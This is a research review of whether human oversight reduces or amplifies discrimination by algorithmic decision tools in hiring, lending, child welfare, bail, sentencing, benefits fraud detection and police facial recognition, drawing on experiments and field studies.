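In an early experiment of this kind, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. They still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. The score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White defendants. A disparity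 can therefore arise from how people respond to a score, and a test of the algorithm alone would miss it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report more mixed results from three experiments in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). To test for automation bias, they gave some participants advice from an algorithm and others the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This selective adherence did not reappear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits,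 in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results.

The null result on automation bias means only that people trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert, and they may have trusted both too much.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

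The applicants were real people. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they borrowed 100 points, invested them to get 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew who would have been a productive employee or a reliable borrower.

They used these results to train two AI models for each sector. The "generic" model predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which removed their direct effect. This is a limited kind of fairness, since income can act as a proxy for gender.

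Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human-resources staff earned points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right, and the bankers earned the amount that one of theirs had repaid. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told them whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

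To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's probability of selection changed if she was a woman instead of a man, or Italian instead of German, all else being equal. Among professionals working without AI, being a woman raised the probability by 4.2 percentage points, so they would choose a woman over an equally good man about 54% of the time. Being Italian lowered it by 2.8 points on average, which could be due to chance. The estimates differ by country, and imply that German professionals would choose an Italian over an equally good German about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals about 51%.

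The AI's advice had little influence on most choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The research centre's summaries each emphasise one of these findings. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from either system. A reader who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that the professionals approved whatever the AI recommended.

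Even this weak influence changed which applicants were successful. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, so the "gender bias" it reduced was a bias against men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and German professionals still favoured German applicants.

The generic AI moved choices towards Germans and men. The shift against Italian applicants was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. How much the AI helped men is unclear, because two accounts of the experiment differ and both plot the effects of each AI instead of giving figures. The shorter paper, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals' bias against men turned into a bias against women. The results chapter of the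 longer report describes a smaller bias against men overall, and a reversal only among male professionals.

The shorter paper also concludes that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Before making any choices, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. These preferences helped to predict whom they chose, but influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. The professionals therefore seem to have kept their prejudices without using an AI's advice to act on them more. This is good evidence that a fair AI does not make its users fair, but it only weakly supports selective adherence.

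Ignoring the advice also cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points on each loan of 100, and would have got 120 if they had followed every recommendation. With the fair AI, they got 107 and would have got 115. Both AIs might do worse with new applicants, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people. Still, a bank considering only these returns would prefer the generic AI, which discriminates but could earn five points more per loan.

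This conflict between profit and fairness also came up in interviews with 13 of the professionals, all volunteers. They distinguished their own prejudices from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with this attitude might notice discrimination and still allow it because it seemed to serve the company. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot establish how common the attitude is, but more training in how the software works would not change it.

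### Choosing candidates with a racially biased AI

In an American experiment, people followed a biased AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 US residents screen CVs online for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The researchers indicated race through names and membership of student associations. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In each of the remaining 1,526 trials, the participant had therefore chosen either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White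 candidates.

Each participant screened one set of CVs without AI and then three sets with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models, which favoured White candidates for both kinds of job. Some participants saw this bias and others saw an equally strong bias against White candidates. The severely biased AI recommended either every White candidate and nobody else, or every non-White candidate and nobody else. The table compares how often the AI favoured White candidates with how often participants chose mostly White candidates.

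| AI recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | Participants | AI, poorly paid jobs | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
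| Severe bias towards others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI or with a neutral AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices had almost the same bias. When it was severely biased, they corrected for the bias slightly, by 9 to 15 percentage points. The results for moderate bias are less certain. Three of the eight differences from having no AI or a neutral AI could be due to chance, though all eight are in the direction of the AI's bias.

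Even careful participants could have followed the AI's recommendations. The four qualified candidates for each job were about equally good, so choosing the ones the AI recommended was reasonable every time. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. Like the benefits caseworker who sees only flagged files, they could make decisions that were each defensible but discriminatory when taken together.

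Asking reviewers whether they rely on an AI would not have exposed the problem either. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the severe bias matched racial stereotypes about status, but changed them by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Gaudeul and colleagues found no link between how much professionals said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. The professionals also rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair.

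Participants' hiring experience, familiarity with AI and racial attitudes did not help to explain their choices. These findings are exploratory and do not prove that experience makes no difference, but they give an employer little reason to assume that a senior recruiter would choose differently.

The mirror-image conditions are relevant in practice because a real AI can favour either side. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of 14 language models, each of which assessed 24,024 pairs of CVs, with one CV from a Black applicant and one from a White applicant. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. A company that trained its reviewers to look for bias against Black applicants could therefore find that its next model had the opposite bias.

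The Washington researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address this problem. Their experiment supports that claim for rules that require only a reviewer. It does not show that oversight would fail if the employer also compared selection rates between groups, which would have exposed the severe bias almost immediately.

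### Why people followed one AI and not the other

The European professionals mostly ignored their AI, while the American participants mostly copied theirs. The task may explain much of this difference. The Americans chose between equally qualified candidates, so the AI's recommendation could break the tie. The Europeans saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and many had firm views about which of these mattered. The Europeans could also earn more by choosing well, while the Americans received a fixed payment.

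The instructions also differed. The European participants knew whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, while the researchers told the American participants only that they wanted to know whether the AI's recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient. Nobody has varied these features one at a time with the same participants, so it is unclear which matters most. An assessor therefore cannot apply a figure such as 55% or 90% from either experiment to another office.

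The generic AI led the professionals to choose fewer Italians, although they rejected even the strongest recommendations about 45% of the time. That rejection rate would have made them look very independent in a company's records.

### How 20 overrides can close a gap or double it

This invented example has two groups of 100 equally qualified applicants. An AI recommends 60 people from group A for interview and 40 from group B, a gap of 20. In every row except the first, reviewers reverse ten recommendations in each group, an override rate of 10%.

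| Recommendations that reviewers reverse | Interviews, group A | Interviews, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% at random | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| Five acceptances and five rejections in each group | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Ten acceptances in A and ten rejections in B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ten rejections in A and ten acceptances in B | 70 | 30 | 40 |

Random overrides shrink the gap a little, even though the reviewers have not noticed any discrimination, because group A has more acceptances to reverse. On average, reviewers reverse six acceptances and four rejections in group A, and four acceptances and six rejections in group B. If they reversed half of all recommendations at random, the gap would disappear, but the result would no longer depend on the AI's advice. A smaller gap after human review therefore does not by itself show that the reviewers are doing a good job.

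In the third row, the reviewers may have corrected ten real mistakes in each group, which would help those applicants but leave the gap unchanged. In the last two rows, the reviewers override the AI selectively. They can close the gap by giving group B the benefit of the doubt, but if they are prejudiced against group B, they can double it by accepting the AI's rejections of those applicants and questioning its acceptances.

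Many employers would have staff review only the rejections. If reviewers reversed 10% of these at random, group A would get 64 interviews and group B would get 46. An employer could truthfully report that human review had helped people in both groups, but the gap would still be 18 interviews.

### Which remedies change outcomes for protected groups

Most proposals for better oversight are meant to change how reviewers respond to an AI. Researchers can find out whether such a change helps protected groups only by measuring which people the reviewers choose, because it can make reviewers more confident or less likely to agree with the AI without reducing the gap between groups.

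#### Explanations

In the European experiment, the AI's grades also explained its advice. A professional with the generic AI might see two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female", so the discrimination was visible. The professionals still followed this AI as often as the fair one. The researchers did not test either AI without explanations, so the explanations may have had some effect.

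Explanations can also reinforce an AI's bias. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people used an AI to guess occupations from short biographies. When the AI's explanations highlighted words that were clearly about gender and irrelevant to the job, people were prompted to override recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced its stereotypical errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This is a problem for hiring software, because a proxy for gender, such as a gap in employment, often looks relevant to the job.

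A more promising approach is to tell reviewers how biased a recommendation may be. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts made parole decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and an explanation of its fairness. The explanations indicated either low or high simulated bias. The researchers measured participants' confidence as well as their decisions, and the explanations made the decisions fairer, as the title states.

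That result may not transfer easily to a real parole board. The participants saw only a few facts about each prisoner, including sex and ethnicity, so they could probably guess the purpose of the experiment. An organisation would also need a reliable measure of bias to put in the explanation, and it could then use that measure to fix the system before asking reviewers to compensate.

#### Warnings

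The European professionals received a clear warning about the generic AI and an equally clear assurance about the fair one, but they did not follow the fair AI more often or rate it as fairer. Everyone with the generic AI received the warning, so people might have followed that AI more without it. Still, the result gives employers little reason to expect much from a similar on-screen notice.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a much stronger warning, and the civil servants tested shortly afterwards did not show selective adherence. Researchers could not randomly assign people to live through a scandal, so this result might reflect public attention or a difference between civil servants and the earlier participants.

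#### Training

Wilson and colleagues tested something similar to the unconscious-bias training that many employers use. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs, and others took it afterwards. The test measured how quickly they sorted words and pictures, as a way to detect whether they associated race with high or low status.

Taking the test first appeared to weaken the influence of stereotypes. The preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13% for well-paid jobs, and the preference for Asian candidates fell by about the same amount for poorly paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies may reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. This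 is reasonable to try, but the evidence is still weak.

The test also seems to have affected how people linked race with jobs, not how they responded to the AI. Wilson and colleagues did not find that it made participants less likely to follow biased recommendations. All participants screened the CVs in the same session as the test, so the experiment cannot show whether any benefit would last until the next working day.

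#### Accountability

In the best-known experiment on this remedy, people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*). This is evidence that accountability can make people check a machine more carefully. The experiment did not test effects on protected groups, since participants monitored instruments rather than choosing between people.

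In hiring, whether reviewers reduce discrimination would depend largely on whom they answer to. The professionals in the European interviews felt responsible to their employers, which already gave them a reason not to challenge those employers. Making such reviewers more accountable for profits could increase discrimination if a biased AI made more money, while making them accountable for unequal results might reduce it, provided they could see the figures for each group.

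People may also feel less responsible when they follow a system. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, apparently because they treat it as an authority. Aylin Caliskan, one of the Washington researchers, wants developers and policymakers to share the responsibility instead of leaving it all to users.

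#### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who has already reached a decision may more easily notice when the AI's advice is odd. Green and Chen tested this idea in a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), using predictions about defendants and borrowers. Some participants made their own prediction before they saw the algorithm's and could then revise it. Other conditions included explanations and feedback. Some of these designs improved people's predictions, but participants used the algorithm in a biased way in every condition.

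Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice does not remove bias they already have. The German professionals preferred German applicants before they saw any advice, so recording their initial choices would have preserved that preference. Deciding first might have prevented the Italian professionals' bias against Italians, which appeared only when they used the generic AI.

The opposite order may work better in some jobs. In data from a Danish recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that candidate lists were fairest by gender when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more people themselves.

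#### Feedback on a reviewer's own decisions

The professionals in the European interviews wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, and this experiment gave them no feedback as they worked. Green and Chen gave some participants feedback after each prediction, and the bias remained. But feedback on individual predictions does not show reviewers that they have rejected, say, twice as many women as men. None of these experiments showed reviewers their own selection rates for each group, so there is no good reason yet to think that this kind of feedback reduces discrimination.

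The feedback would also be informative only after many decisions. Suppose a reviewer has assessed 200 men and 200 women, and accepted 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The margin of error for this 10-point gap is about 10 points, so the reviewer could plausibly have no bias at all. After 12 choices, as in the European experiment, the feedback would be almost useless. An employer could get a clearer result sooner by combining the decisions of a whole department, but would then have to find out who or what was causing the gap.

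### What is missing from a laboratory task

None of these participants decided whether anyone got a job, a loan or parole. The American participants earned $8.65 regardless of whom they chose. In the European experiment, each professional's choices determined a payment of a few euros to themselves and to an applicant. A recruiter who will work with the person she hires might choose more carefully. She might also be more reluctant to override the AI if her manager would blame her for a bad choice that it had recommended against.

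The tasks were also short, with twelve pairs of applicants or four sets of CVs, so they cannot show how people behave after six months with the same system. People might learn where it goes wrong and start to correct it, or they might stop checking because it is usually right. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because a better one made them less attentive.

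Participants worked alone, nobody compared results across reviewers, and rejected applicants could not appeal. The experiments therefore mainly test what one person can notice and correct, and many workplaces that claim to have human oversight offer little more than that. The experiments cannot show how much a second reviewer, an appeal or monthly monitoring would improve the results.

The experiments also began after people had applied, but knowing that an AI will judge applications may change who applies. Gaudeul and colleagues cite field experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in which women were more motivated to apply because they saw the AI as fairer. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Rau and Rilke, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants decide whether to apply for competitive work under a human evaluator, a language model or either of two combinations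 of both. If one of these arrangements discouraged women from applying, even a perfectly fair reviewer could not choose the women who had not applied.

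## Records and investigations of decision systems in use

Caseworkers, judges and recruiters who use a decision system leave records of what it recommended and what they did. Unlike the experiments, these records cover decisions that affected people's lives, made by staff who worked with the same system for months or years. But researchers can rarely assign systems at random, so they have to base their comparisons on how an organisation happened to introduce a system, or on a mistake the organisation made.

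### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For the rest, a call worker decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given each of these reports a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to estimate how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from the home or receive another report. Reports with the highest risk of removal are labeled "mandatory", though a worker can close one with a supervisor's approval.

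After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been getting some inputs wrong, often entering a zero when the family's history should have produced another value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this error as an accidental experiment. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

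The workers used the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They did not always follow the tool, however, and investigated 66% of all reports with the label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the others.

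The investigators who visited the families did not see the scores, so their decisions are a useful check. They offered services to more than half of the underrated families in that band and to 15% of the others they visited.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Workers had heard the call, and they could look up the original records, which still showed the missing history. They had learned the job without scores, so workers who joined later might find it harder to notice a bad score. The tool also did not explain its scores, and an explanation might have discouraged workers from opening the records.

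The study's main weakness is that the "correct" score is what the tool should have calculated, which may not be what the family's situation warranted. The recalculated score was based on the same records that workers used, so their agreement with it shows that they read the files but not that they would notice an error in them. The recalculation also used later versions of the records, in which, for example, the county might have identified a different adult as the suspected abuser.

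The mistaken label probably still did some harm. More than half of the wrongly labelled reports led to an investigation, but most of the errors were small, so many of these families would have had fairly high scores anyway.

### Does the tool or the worker narrow the racial gap?

A tool that works as designed can still treat groups differently. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the county's actual decisions with those the tool would have made by itself. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The last row of this table covers a hypothetical case in which the county investigated every child in the tool's high-risk band.

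| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In the first analysis, the gaps were 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers with the tool, so this finding held after the correction. But the tool, which had originally looked 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, looked 2 points less accurate with the new data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better. Some children had appeared under several identity numbers, and the new data and exclusion rules cut the sample from 51,750 children to 35,697. Other administrative records may have similar problems.

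The tool's larger gap in the last row may come partly from investigating more families. The tool alone would have investigated about 59% of the Black and White children combined, while the workers investigated about 47%. But a stricter cut-off would not remove the gap. If the county had investigated only the children with the mandatory label, about 27% of the total, it would have investigated 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the White children, a gap of almost 12 points.

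Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by about half.

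The two comparisons have different uses. A county deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how it would change the decisions of existing staff. An assessor deciding how much credit to give those staff as a safeguard needs the figure for the tool alone, even if that figure is theoretical, because it is the closest thing to a measure of inherent risk. Both research teams could be right, since the workers and the tool may each act as a check on the other.

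Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the gap most among the highest-risk reports, removing about two-thirds of it. The county investigates most of these reports by default unless a supervisor agrees to close them. The gap therefore narrowed most where the county had made it hardest for workers to depart from the recommendation, which complicates the view that human discretion is the safeguard. Differences between individual workers also shrank, especially at the extremes.

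The gap can shrink without fewer Black families facing an investigation. Logan Stapleton said in an article on the Pulitzer Center website that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families". In the table, the share of Black children investigated barely changes. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool led workers to investigate high-risk White families they had previously missed. The share of reports that workers closed but where the authorities then removed a child within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children.

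The main threat to a before-and-after comparison is that something else changed at the same time, such as another effort to reduce racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign of a trend before 2016, but in their yearly figures the overall gap fell sharply and then partly returned. The reduction lasted only in the high-risk group. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the tool under contract and still work with the county, which they disclose. These ties do not make the results wrong, but an independent team should repeat the analysis.

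An experiment elsewhere avoids the timing problem because the researchers randomized when workers could see a risk score. In *Better Together?* (2025), access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One explanation is that workers had relied on stereotypes because they lacked better information, and a low score prompted them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, only 4% of the children in that setting were Black, so the estimate is based on few families.

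None of these studies covers every protected characteristic. The MacArthur Foundation reports that two American organisations it funds, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, found that the Allegheny tool marked parents with disabilities as risky. The tool uses behavioural health data, which often indicate a disability, and offers no way to amend past data. A worker who checks the score against the same records will find the same entries, so this check is unlikely to protect a disabled parent.

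### Judges who follow leniency for some defendants

American judges decide whether a defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. Kentucky judges already had access to each defendant's predicted risk level before June 2011. That month, the state began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. In the scoring table reproduced by the Minneapolis Fed, 13 points counted as moderate risk and 14 as high risk, so almost identical defendants could receive different recommendations.

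*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared decisions on both sides of that line before and after the change. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line. The scores had not changed, so better predictions cannot explain the increase. Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame, and the recommendation lets them share responsibility with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime.

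The main threat to the result is that the new law also obliged judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases and reduced the estimated effect accordingly. A separate check looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The prediction could give judges no new information about them, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

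Judges applied this leniency unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky's reform. Judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

A recommendation can therefore help both groups and still increase inequality. Suppose judges release 30% of both Black and White defendants with the same risk score. After the reform, they release 40% of the Black defendants and 48% of the White defendants. Both release rates rise, but judges now treat people with the same score differently, entirely because of their overrides. The Intercept (2020) reported a similar complaint about risk scores in general, that judges who ignore the recommendations have undercut the tools' limited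 success. Reformers quoted in the article also doubt the data behind the scores, so they would not be satisfied if judges followed every recommendation.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies and told judges that the aim was to reduce the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges used them. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but the total amount of imprisonment did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac also found racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. According to the abstract, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was White.

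Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with the recommendations and found that racial disparities might have increased slightly, so the findings do not show that Virginia should have made the recommendations binding. The largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Young people tend to score as high risk, and judges had apparently been making allowances for their age. The judges' discretion thus worked against Black defendants in one respect but favoured young defendants. An assessor who looked only at race or only at age would reach the wrong overall conclusion about the judges.

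The simulation assumes that nothing else would change if judges lost their discretion, which is doubtful because prosecutors and defence lawyers might negotiate differently if they knew the sentence in advance. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret the judges' systematic departures as a sign that they had aims other than the tool's. For example, a judge may agree completely with the predicted risk and still think a 19-year-old deserves another chance.

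### Managers who overrule a job test

Fifteen companies that employ low-skilled service workers introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used records of about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception when a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating.

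Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a typical increase in exceptions to the test's recommendations (one standard deviation) went with jobs that were 6–7% shorter. If managers had made these exceptions because interviews revealed something the test missed, more exceptions should have led to better staff. The length of employment matters to these companies because half of their recruits leave within about three months, after weeks of paid training. Where the companies measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

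Some applicants whom managers passed over were later hired there, which allows a more direct comparison. Those with green or yellow ratings stayed roughly 12–14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main threat to the study's conclusion is that the data do not include job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turn the job down has to hire yellow ones and will appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies and found similar results, which makes this problem less likely but does not rule it out.

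The study is often relevant to arguments about discrimination, but it does not measure discrimination. It uses "bias" to mean any preference that leads to worse hires, and it does not break down the results by sex or ethnic origin. The managers' exceptions might have harmed or helped a protected group. If the test gave parents lower scores because they leave such jobs sooner, a manager who overruled it could have made hiring more equal while reducing the average time that hires stayed in the job.

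### What separates the good overrides from the bad

The Allegheny workers had information the tool lacked because they had heard the call. A judge setting bail decides within minutes and has little time to learn more than the score already reflects. The hiring managers had interviewed applicants, but for a simple, repetitive job they seem to have learned less from the interviews than they believed. Hoffman and colleagues accept that a manager's impressions could be more valuable for complex jobs.

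Decision-makers also face different consequences for different mistakes. A judge who releases someone may read about the consequences in a newspaper, but nobody writes about the defendant who would have caused no trouble and spent a month in jail. Allegheny's call workers learn what happened to a family only in rare cases, such as a child's death, and this must encourage them to investigate when in doubt. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so someone else had to deal with a bad choice. In each job, the overrides that are safest for the decision-maker may not be the ones that protect people best.

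A reviewer can reduce a system's bias only if the reviewer is less biased in the same direction. In Allegheny, the racial gap in workers' decisions before the tool was introduced was less than half the gap the tool alone would have produced, so their involvement reduced the tool's gap. In Virginia, judges added a racial disparity to one already in the scores. Before deployment, an organisation can test its staff without the system and compare their gap with the system's. If the staff's gap is larger, letting them override the system is unlikely to help.

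These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them by changing one condition at a time. The places also differ in their laws, the quality of their data and who uses the system. Allegheny may be an unusually favourable case, because a county that admits a software fault and shares its records with critics probably runs its hotline with more care than most.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

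Journalists, courts and regulators usually investigate a system after it has hurt someone, so their cases are not a random sample. They cannot show how often human review fails, because the errors that caseworkers catch and correct are rarely reported. The cases are useful because investigators can reconstruct what the reviewers knew and were able to do, which large datasets seldom record.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to score each application for childcare benefits. The model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Employees reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

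On paper, an employee examined every high-risk application. But according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the model gave employees only a risk score, with no reason for it. Employees could not see that nationality had contributed to the score, so they could not discount it. They also had to look for problems without knowing what had raised the score, and a form with many entries will often contain some mistake.

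Under the strict interpretation of the law at the time, parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. The authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

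An accurate reviewer would not have solved the problem. In an invented example that shows why, errors are equally common among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the model sends three times as many non-Dutch applicants for review.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a paperwork error | 100 | 100 |
| Applications selected for review | 50 | 150 |
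| Errors that reviewers find | 5 | 15 |

Although the reviewers make no mistakes, three times as many non-Dutch as Dutch families have to repay their benefits. The other 95 Dutch families with errors keep their money because nobody reviews their files. If the tax authority trained its next model on these results without accounting for how many files were reviewed in each group, the model would predict three times as many errors for non-Dutch applicants. The true error rate is 10% in both groups, the same as the rate in the reviewed files.

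The model was only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because officials investigated a whole childcare agency and stopped the benefits of all its customers. Staff also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. The human reviewers therefore worked in an organisation that, like the model, treated foreigners as a higher fraud risk. A reviewer who disagreed with a score would have had to disagree with colleagues too.

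### How a face match contaminates the human check

Police facial recognition compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. American police departments commonly describe a result as a lead that officers have to confirm before an arrest. The formal level of automation is therefore low, and the person who confirms the match is often an eyewitness.

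Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had linked a blurry image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. The police put this photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the video from which the image came, so her identification was another comparison of the same two pictures. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had not committed.

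A real eyewitness can make the same error. In an ordinary line-up, the police have some other reason to suspect one of the people, such as a fingerprint or a tip, and the witness adds new information. After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because he looks like the offender. If he is innocent, the software has found a lookalike among perhaps millions of people, and the five others in the line-up resemble the offender less. A witness who honestly tries to choose the closest face will tend to choose him. That choice then seems to confirm the software's match, but both are based on the same resemblance.

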